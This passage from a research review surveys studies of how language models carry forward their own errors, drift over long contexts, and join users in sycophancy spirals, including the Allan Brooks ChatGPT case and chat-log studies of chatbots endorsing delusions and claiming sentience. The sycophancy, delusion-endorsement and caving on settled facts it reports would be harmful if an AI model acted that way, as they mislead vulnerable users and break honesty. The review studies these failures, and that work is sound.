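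Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and scored each addition separately so that an incorrect earlier total didn't automatically make the next answer incorrect. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still did worse after a faulty one.

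The models had the dictionary in front of them throughout, so they had no reason to believe anything false about it. More likely, they continued the transcript in the style in which it began. Sinha and colleagues compare this to drifting towards a personality that makes errors. On that reading, the model's mistakes count as evidence about what kind of writer is producing the transcript, and the result is careless arithmetic rather than a false belief.

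### The same mistake in someone else's mouth

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who made the mistake. He took an error such as "1 + 1 = 3" and put it either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, with everything else identical. He then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after its own error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}$$

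A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

A model that corrects an error when the user makes it must know the right answer, so when it misses the same error in its own output, the failure lies in checking. This resembles a second factor that depends on the source of the idea, since the model checks other people's claims but often doesn't start checking its own. But adding only the word "Wait" after the error cut this blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would be surprising if the models were convinced of what they had written.

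Tsui traces the problem to training data. The typical answer in the usual collections of examples contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical answer in two collections written by reasoning models contains between 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model collections reduced one model's blind spot by 76%. Two small models also corrected more of their own errors when Tsui steered their internal activity towards its state when the user had made the error.

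Tsui acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of who wrote an error from the effect of where it appears. An error in the model's answer comes where the answer would normally end, so some models may stop because they have finished. Planted errors also exaggerate the problem. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

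### Do reasoning models recover?

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. The Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested also stopped being affected by past mistakes when thinking was switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted reasoning about an unrelated question, such as one on photosynthesis, into a model's chain of thought while it worked on a maths problem. Most models easily identified the passage as irrelevant when shown it separately, but they tended to continue it when it appeared as their own thinking, and their accuracy fell sharply. Larger models were no better at recovering from a short irrelevant passage, and were often worse. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably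 when the inserted reasoning contained a wrong solution, but accuracy stayed below what the models achieved without any inserted reasoning.

Starting afresh seems to protect a reasoning model. When Sinha and colleagues read the chains of thought, they found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers at all. A mistake inside the current chain of thought is harder for a model to ignore.

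In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a model can identify a solution as wrong and still follow it. They gave 11 reasoning models incorrect drafts, written by strong open models, and told them to verify each draft before solving the problem. On competition maths, most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. The worst affected, GPT-OSS-20B, fell from 52% to 18% on one set of problems after a single wrong draft. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most six points.

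Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions step by step in a puzzle where the task is to make 24 from four numbers. New attempts still resembled the rejected draft more closely than attempts made without it. This is good evidence that an error can carry over without the model believing it, since a model that has just accepted that a solution is wrong doesn't believe that solution in any useful sense.

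The effect can still compound. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, it became less accurate with each round. Taking a majority vote among separate attempts made it more accurate, because mistakes in one attempt could not affect the others.

Models also rarely change their answers while they reflect. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) located every candidate answer in the chains of thought of eight reasoning models working on maths problems. In over 90% of cases, the next candidate answer either matched the previous one or was still correct. In most models, a wrong answer was followed by a right one in under 2% of cases. The reasoning after the first candidate answer took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

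Those figures make the models look more stubborn than they are, because many first answers were correct and a good reasoner should confirm a correct answer. If 80% of first answers are right, for example, reflection can add at most 20 points, and a gain of 3 means it corrected about one wrong answer in seven. The models with implanted facts are a clearer case of early commitment, because they almost never switched sides once they had taken one.

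### Attachment to a first answer

To show entrenchment, an experiment has to give a model contrary evidence and check whether the model's own words weaken the effect of that evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) did this by asking a model to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy, and chose again. In half the trials the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

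Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 85% and 39%. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible.

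Kumaran and colleagues ruled out that the model was only copying. In an easy task about even numbers, they replaced its correct answers with wrong ones, and the model changed 74.5% of the wrong ones. In another experiment, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, and the effect disappeared.

This is the best evidence here that a model's own words can make its mistakes harder to correct. It only partly fits the theory of self-delusion. A model that treats all text as written by informed experts should become more confident after seeing anyone's answer, but this model's confidence rose only when the answer was labelled as its own. Kumaran and colleagues suggest the cause is a drive for self-consistency, similar to people's tendency to favour options they have already chosen.

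Unlike most patients' delusions, however, the attachment was fairly easy to overcome, because the model overreacted to criticism. With its first answer hidden, contrary advice shifted its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, whereas supporting advice had roughly the right effect. On a question with two options, advice with a stated accuracy of 50% carries no information, but the model usually followed such advice when it contradicted the first answer, unless the model's confidence in that answer was above 77%. When the answer was visible and the advice contradicted it, the model's attachment to its answer and its overreaction to criticism partly cancelled out, leaving it only about 9 points more confident than it should have been.

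A model can also talk itself further into an opinion when nobody disagrees. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, start from a rule about rational belief. If you expect to be more confident tomorrow, you should already be more confident today, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of your next change of mind from your present opinion. They test this by fitting a line to many changes of belief:

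$$\Delta b = \beta_1 \, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

Here $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the initial belief, $\Delta b$ is the change after reasoning, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is random error. The score is $\beta_1$, which should be zero. A score of 0.1 means a belief starting at 80% rises, on average, 2 points more than one starting at 60%.

A second model read the reasoning and estimated these beliefs. Six models reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers, and the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for opinions. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the drift can add up over several steps. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, no score differed reliably from zero.

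Part of this drift could be stylistic, if answers open cautiously and end firmly. But higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that the models' reasoning favoured the side they started on. He and colleagues call this "belief entrenchment", but they didn't test whether the opinions would survive new outside evidence, so what they measured is closer to self-persuasion.

A score of zero wouldn't rule out self-delusion either. In the example with two boxes, a random guess is equally likely to move the belief from 0.5 up to 0.9 or down to 0.1. The average change is zero, but the model still ends up nearly certain of something it made up.

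### Telling its own words from the user's

To treat its guesses as interventions, a model would have to keep track of which words are its own. Psychologists call the human version of this ability reality monitoring, which means distinguishing what one has perceived from what one has imagined. They have linked its failures to hallucinations and delusions in schizophrenia.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a standard test for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. On some trials the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. On others it received one word and had to supply a partner. It then had to say where the second word had come from.

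When asked immediately, the models identified all of their own words. For words they had been given, accuracy ranged from about chance to 100%, and most errors occurred when a model had miscopied the word.

The models performed very differently when they completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources, correctly identifying only 38% of their own words and 76% of the words they had been given. The higher figure mostly reflects a bias towards answering "given", since the models also gave that answer for about 62% of their own words. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception and could tell the two apart fairly well. People doing similar tasks also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw, though they usually perform well above chance.

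The models failed to use the information they needed, even though the whole conversation was still in their context. Telling them after each answer whether they were right raised their accuracy on their own words to 57% but lowered it on the given words, also to 57%. One model, Gemma 3 12B, began to answer the wrong way round. After the delay, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

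These results seem to conflict with Tsui's, since his models responded differently to their own errors and the user's. But he tested them immediately after the error, and a model's behaviour can depend on who wrote something even if the model can't later report who wrote it. Ranjan and colleagues warn that a model that confuses its own words with the user's may treat its own mistakes as facts from the user. Their experiment can't show whether this happens, because the words in its pairs were neither true nor false.

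## How does a long context change what a model believes?

A long context can change a model's opinions considerably and lead some models into plain factual errors. Besides the model's own words, the context may include hours of conversation, whole books and web search results. Context drift is any change in what a model says or does as this text builds up.

Drift could produce entrenched false beliefs, but it could also mean that models hold too few firm beliefs to be deluded. To tell which, researchers have to measure both how easily a context leads a model to adopt a view and how easily later text in the same context leads the model to drop it.

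### Talking and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the question again. In some runs, the model debated another model, or the other model tried to persuade it over ten rounds. In others, the model read long texts or did its own research on the web.

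The debates and persuasion covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 27.2%. Geng and colleagues think Claude changed its position less often partly because it often refused the risky requests, and its refusals tended to convince the other model that the requests were harmful.

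In the reading tests, models read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing and answered 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control. Grok 4 changed sides on 27.2% of the questions after reading, and on 10.8% after doing its own research, which brought mostly short excerpts and summaries into its context. The models' stated views tended to move towards the politics of the text.

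Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour, by giving the models tasks where their choice of tool implied a position. When GPT-5 and Claude faced persuasion, their stated beliefs moved in the early rounds, while their choices kept changing as the conversation got longer. After debates, Claude changed its choices in 40.0% of cases, more often than it changed its stated view. A model believes something in the functional sense only if it both says it and acts on it, so many of these shifts were incomplete changes of belief.

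It is unclear what in a text changes a model's beliefs. For a smaller set of questions and texts, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases whether it read the full conservative texts or versions with the 200 most relevant sentences masked. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information. But the ten most relevant sentences alone changed Grok 4's view in 76.7% of cases, so specific information seems to matter too. A political book probably repeats its outlook so often that much of it remains after 200 sentences are masked.

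None of these shifts is a false belief in itself. No experiment can settle whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and someone who hears a good argument about a moral dilemma should sometimes change position. Geng and colleagues also measured each shift immediately after the task, so they don't know how long it would have lasted or what would have reversed it.

### Why a slow change can end in a sudden switch

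A model's answers can seem unaffected by a long run of text and then change within a few messages. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain this with Bayes' rule. They showed small open models up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular character would, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as that character would.

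They describe the result with a formula for the log odds, which are the logarithm of the odds that the new view $c$ is right rather than the alternative $c'$, given the context $x$:

$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

$b$ is the log odds before any examples, which is strongly negative for a view the model would normally reject. $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ is how much weight they have. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before. The last term is for activation steering, with strength $m$ and effect $a$. Steering adds the same amount however many examples there are, so it works like a change in the model's prior belief.

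Suppose, for illustration, that the prior log odds are −6 and that $N$ examples add $\sqrt{N}$. The model then reaches log odds of zero, a probability of 0.5, at 36 examples. If steering adds another 2, it reaches that point at 16 examples.

| Number of examples | Log odds | Belief in the new view | Belief with steering of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
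| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The first four examples raise the log odds by 2, and so do the 20 examples between the 16th and the 36th. But the first four raise belief by less than two percentage points, while the later 20 raise it by 38. Someone who tested the model early on would see almost no effect, even though evidence was already building up. If the model always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, its answer flips around the 36th example, even if that example is no different from the others.

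The formula fits well. For Llama 3.1 8B, its predictions for data not used in the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. It also worked when the examples gave financial news the wrong labels, such as by swapping "positive" and "negative". That test is closer to teaching the model something false. But the formula was fitted to averages over many contexts in small models, and the pattern no longer held when the steering was very strong.

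In these experiments, every example pointed the same way. If contrary examples counted equally, the imaginary model above would be easy to correct, whereas a delusion resists correction. After 64 examples in favour of the new view, 12 against it would bring the log odds to $-6 + (64-12)/\sqrt{76}$, which is just below zero. It takes 36 examples to move the model to the new view and only 12 to move it back, because its prior still favours the old view.

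### Does drift keep going?

A long conversation can also change which character a model seems to be playing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models answer questions as 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates the usual helpful assistant from the other characters. They then tracked the models' position along this direction during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns.

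The models stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case study, a drifting model reinforced a user's delusional beliefs.

Lu and colleagues conclude that this drift depends more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before. The content of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell along the direction. If so, a practical question about code should bring the assistant persona back, whereas a patient's delusion doesn't disappear when someone changes the subject. But each message also depends on the conversation that led up to it, so the result is not quite so clear-cut.

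Lu and colleagues could also keep a model from drifting by using a method called activation capping. Whenever the model's activity along the assistant direction fell below its normal range, they raised it to the bottom of that range.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that drift tends to level off. At each turn of a conversation, the researchers compared the next-word probabilities of three open models with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a standard for staying on task. The gap fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing, and reminding the models of their goal reduced it. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders lowered the estimated stable level from 20.4 to 17.6 on the paper's scale.

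The conversations were short, only eight turns in one of the tasks, and they tested whether models kept to a goal, not what they believed. Levelling off isn't necessarily reassuring either, because delusions are also stable. It matters whether a model settles near the truth and whether evidence can still change its beliefs.

### Too pliable to be deluded?

A model whose views depend on whatever it has just read hardly seems capable of delusion. Experiments by Sokol and colleagues support this objection, because they concerned settled facts rather than opinions. The researchers challenged eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They gave no evidence against the facts, but appealed to trust and friendship or argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything.

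All the models could be talked out of facts they had firmly defended at first. The older models usually conceded within three to eight turns. Newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, often recognised and rejected appeals to friendship but conceded to longer philosophical arguments. Sokol and colleagues note that the models held their position while they had a rebuttal and conceded when they ran out. People would normally still believe that 2 + 2 = 4 after losing an argument about it to a clever sceptic.

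The results may overstate how easily the models give way. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it accepted the falsehood or suspended judgment in any one of five runs. They didn't test people with the same conversations for comparison. Some of the models may also have been playing along, although the researchers excluded answers that were openly hypothetical.

A model that is easily persuaded of a false view could still be hard to talk out of it. Capgras patients show a similar pattern: they accept a very improbable idea on thin evidence and then refuse to give it up. Once GPT-4o had accepted that the Earth was flat, it produced new explanations for the horizon, the disappearance of ships and the cycle of day and night. Sokol and colleagues didn't test whether it would have defended these explanations against contrary evidence.

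### Easy in, hard out

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested what happens when a user takes back a false claim. The user argued more and more insistently for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim. Shnaidman compared the probability the model gave that answer afterwards with the probability it gave in a conversation without pressure. The difference measures hysteresis, a term from physics for the dependence of a system's present state on its history.

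The effect of asking a model to ignore the earlier messages varied greatly. On questions about common misconceptions, pressure raised the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the wrong answer from 10% to 93%, and the request lowered it to 11%. On a harder set of questions, pressure raised the probability for Mistral 7B from 9% to 92%, and the request lowered it only to 75%.

Shnaidman tried several remedies on seven open models with two sets of questions each, which makes 14 combinations. A combination counted as recovered only if the model's accuracy, confidence and other measures all returned almost to normal:

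| Remedy after the pressure | Combinations that recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier messages | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction warns about the earlier messages | 2 |
| The model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A restatement of the facts of the task replaces it | 12 |
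| Shnaidman deletes the conversation | 14 |

When a user admits to having been wrong, the model loses its only reason for giving the false answer, so even a sycophantic model should drop it. Most of the models did not fully recover, which is evidence that a false view can persist after the pressure that produced it is gone.

The reason may be that the models add up messages without working out which ones still count. In five combinations with large effects, Shnaidman removed the pressure a step at a time. The wrong answer was 46 percentage points more likely than normal with the whole history present, 41 points without the most insistent message, 28 points without the two most insistent kinds, and no more likely than normal once all the pressure was gone. The belief-dynamics formula would predict roughly this pattern if the models treated a retraction as just one more message on the other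 side, instead of understanding, as people do, that it cancels what came before it.

Evidence worked much better than retraction. When Shnaidman left the pressure in the context but added trusted information based on the answer key, average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after a simple request to ignore the pressure. The models may partly have been copying the answer from the new text. Still, a patient with a firm delusion resists this kind of correction, so the false views in this experiment were at most weakly entrenched.

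The largest model in the experiment had only 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may recover more easily. The histories contained both the user's arguments and the models' own wrong answers, so Shnaidman couldn't tell whether the models were still deferring to the user or staying consistent with their own earlier answers.

### Getting lost without any pressure

Models can get stuck on a mistake even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary tasks one piece at a time. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which would take three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which changes the right answer to five hours.

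All 15 models did worse when the information arrived in pieces, by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. Combining the same pieces into one message barely hurt performance. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too soon and then rely on that answer when new information arrived. Their best attempts suffered much less than their average ones, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. So the models could often still solve the problem, but an early mistake could ruin the rest of the conversation.

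Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 90.9% it scored when it received the same list of facts at the start. The final message contained all the information the model needed, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering its score.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think the problem lies in the interaction between user and model. They argue that models misread what users want when a request is incomplete, and that closing this gap greatly reduces the loss. This explains well why the first answer goes wrong, but it is less clear why a model would keep misreading the request once it is complete.

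Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, argue that models make errors because they stick to their earlier reasoning. In some of their tests, a user stated a problem with wrong figures and then corrected them one by one. The model's final answer closely resembled its previous one, whether or not the previous reasoning was sound. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they traced between 70% and 90% of the wrong final answers to earlier replies. The resemblance alone proves little, because the right solution to a corrected problem often follows the same steps with different numbers. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that the models usually solved when given all the facts at once, so a lack of ability can't explain most of the errors.

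They could also train much of this inertia away. They rewarded a model for replies that its original version would have been likely to give if it had received all the correct information in one message. Training this way on maths problems also helped with code. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a similar remedy for agents. In identical situations, agents showed more inertia with a long history in their context than with a short one, and the training taught them to prefer the actions they would have chosen with a short history.

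Newer models still have the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test by Laban and colleagues on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores fell by 14 to 22 points, with Luna falling least and the much smaller Qwen3-14B falling most.

Li and colleagues tested how much of this came from the models' own words by replacing each earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 50.9% of the failures but turned 14.7% of the successes into failures. Because there were more successes than failures to begin with, the overall success rate rose only from 69% to 75%. Some of the corrections were probably luck, since a model that has failed once may succeed on a second try anyway. Removing the replies helped when a model had to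 call software tools but hurt when it was writing code, presumably because its earlier drafts were useful.

Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with the full instructions, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. When they ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times each, 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

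## How do a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief together?

A user and a chatbot can reinforce a false belief together when each treats the other's replies as support for it, a pattern called a sycophancy spiral. For example, a user might suggest an idea, and the model agrees and adds some details. The user takes this as an informed second opinion and restates the idea more confidently. The model's context now contains both the firmer statement and its own earlier agreement, which make it more likely to agree again. After a few rounds both sound sure, although neither has added any evidence.

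Such a loop can leave a person with a false belief, but it is less clear whether the model also comes to hold that belief or only repeats it.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

*Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, The New York Times, 2025) describes a three-week conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter. Brooks began by asking about the number pi, and the conversation grew into what he believed was a revolutionary mathematical theory. He repeatedly asked whether the theory was real, and ChatGPT kept assuring him that it was.

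Brooks eventually described the theory to Google's Gemini, which had not seen his conversation with ChatGPT. Gemini put the chance of the theory being real at close to zero. When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it conceded after some argument.

Gemini's verdict probably had more to do with its empty context than with greater skill at judging mathematics. When Hill and Freedman had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude pick up the original conversation partway through, both carried on much as ChatGPT had.

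### Training on approval

Chatbots agree so readily partly because of how developers train them. People rate a model's answers, and the model is then trained to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the answers are accurate. Training on those ratings therefore rewards agreement as well as accuracy. The paper also describes a test on mathematical and medical questions in which, in about 15% of cases, models gave up a correct answer to fit a user's mistaken belief.

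In an extreme example from April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check.

Companies also have a commercial reason to make chatbots agreeable. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) recounts that OpenAI made GPT-5 less agreeable, users complained that it was cold, and the company made it friendlier again within weeks.

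Accepting a user's delusion may be more dangerous than flattering the user. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) scored praise for the user separately from acceptance of the user's delusion. Praise sometimes appeared in safe answers and was missing from several of the most harmful ones, in which the model treated the delusion as true and based its reply on it.

### Can a perfectly rational user spiral?

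It is tempting to blame these spirals on gullible users. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that idea by simulating a user who always updates by Bayes' rule. The user and a chatbot discuss a claim that is either true or false, such as that vaccines are dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as her current confidence in it. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
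2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question.
3. The bot reports one of them. An impartial reply gives a true fact picked at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if the bot has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

In the simulations the claim is false, and the user starts out 50% confident in it. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. A reply that supports the false claim therefore multiplies the user's odds on it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a reply against it divides them by 1.5. One supporting reply takes her from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if her confidence reaches 99% within 100 rounds, which takes 12 more supporting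 replies than opposing ones.

Whether she gets there depends on how likely the next reply is to support the false claim. These are the chances for an impartial bot, and for two bots that reply sycophantically 80% of the time:

| User's confidence in the false claim | Impartial bot | Sycophantic bot that can invent facts | Sycophantic bot limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 40% |
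| 60% | 40% | 56% | 44% |
| 77% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| 92% | 40% | 82% | 56% |
| 99% | 40% | 87% | 59% |

The impartial bot's replies favour the truth however confident the user is, so fewer than 1% of conversations end in a spiral. When the bot can invent facts, its replies favour the false claim once the user is more than about 53% confident in it. A single supporting reply at the start takes her past that point. On these figures, about 44% of conversations with this bot end in a spiral.

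In the simulations, a bot that gave sycophantic replies only 10% of the time still led to significantly more spirals than an impartial bot. A bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage.

Limiting the sycophantic bot to true facts raised the tipping point to 76%, because the bot sometimes had nothing supportive to report, but a selection of true facts could still mislead the user. Warning her that the bot might be sycophantic let her estimate how sycophantic it was as they talked, and spirals became much rarer. They were still more common than with an impartial bot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, she could detect the sycophancy. A warned user did worse with the bot that kept to true facts than with the one that invented facts, presumably because selective truths are harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks also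 came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but kept spiralling.

The unwarned user is rational only in a narrow sense. She calculates perfectly, but she wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial and never questions that assumption. She also gets newly drawn facts every round, whereas a real chatbot may repeat the same encouragement in new words. Still, the simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require bad reasoning, which fits Maher's view of delusions better than an account that requires a second factor in the user.

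The simulated bot has no beliefs. Its replies depend only on the user's latest opinion, so if she changed her mind, it would immediately start agreeing with her new view. This kind of spiral can therefore occur when only the user believes the false claim.

### What happens in real conversations

Real chatbots don't seem to switch sides so easily. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people, many from a support group, who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They had another language model label each message for 28 features and checked a sample by hand.

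In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told the user that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% they claimed or implied that they were sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. The paper also gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages it labels sycophantic, over 70% and over 80%, but its definition includes restating what the user said, which a good listener also does.

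In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 such users to work out who was influencing whom. By their labels, the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of messages and the users in only 15.3%. They then modelled the log odds that a speaker's next message would endorse a delusion:

$$\text{log odds} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{other}}\, z_{\text{other}} + \beta_{\text{self}}\, z_{\text{self}}$$

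Here $\alpha$ is the speaker's baseline. Each $z$ rises whenever the other party, or the speaker, endorses a delusion, then fades with every turn. Each $\beta$ is the strength of that influence. The half-life is the number of turns a message takes to lose half its influence.

| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life in turns | Average contribution to the log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
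| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but most of the effect was gone within a turn or two. The chatbot's influence on itself lasted much longer, and its effects added up because the chatbots endorsed delusions so often. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion again. It was the strongest of the four influences in real conversations, but Chandra's simulated bot lacks it because the bot doesn't remember what it has said.

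This could happen because the model treats its own words as evidence, or because conversations stay on a topic. If a user spends an hour asking about a theory of faster-than-light travel, the chatbot's replies will resemble one another whether or not each one influences the next. The labels may add to the effect. The model that assigned them read the three preceding messages as well as the one it was judging, so it could have carried its judgment over from one message to the next.

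Mehta and colleagues also found that their model fitted the logs far better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. The chatbots' messages therefore helped to predict what users wrote next, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the chatbots caused it. The logs also can't show how common spirals are, because all 19 people had reported harm and Moore and colleagues had left out logs that showed no delusions.

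### Giving the same delusion to different models

Experiments can show which models reinforce a user's delusion. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns. In each, a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed delusion, and finally asks for help acting on it. A judge model scored replies 0 for challenging the delusion, 1 for continuing without taking a side and 2 for agreeing or elaborating. The average score was 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best at 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Flash worst at 1.34.

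The models offered a safety intervention, such as advice to seek professional help, in about 37% of the turns that called for one. They did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion or the plan. Models that confirmed delusions also tended to help with harmful requests. But the user's lines were written in advance, so the test measured only how the models responded to the user, not whether their replies would make a user more convinced.

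Nicholls and colleagues examined how the length of a conversation affects a chatbot's answers. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. By the end, Lee believed that he lived in a computer simulation he could edit, and the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then sent new messages from Lee to five other models, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all of it. The models received Anima's lines as their own earlier replies. In one of the new messages, Lee proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each answer from 0 to 3 for risk and, separately, for safety.

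GPT-4o's risk score rose as it was given more of the conversation history, from 0.77 with none to 1.50 with half and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its rise with added history was not statistically significant.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were safer after 50 turns. Claude's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 and GPT-5.2's from 1.71 to 2.71. Both used what Lee had said earlier as evidence that he was unwell, and both apologised for having encouraged him. With the full history, Claude's score fell slightly, to 2.47. In one answer, Claude urged Lee not to recruit followers but assured him that their "resonance" was real.

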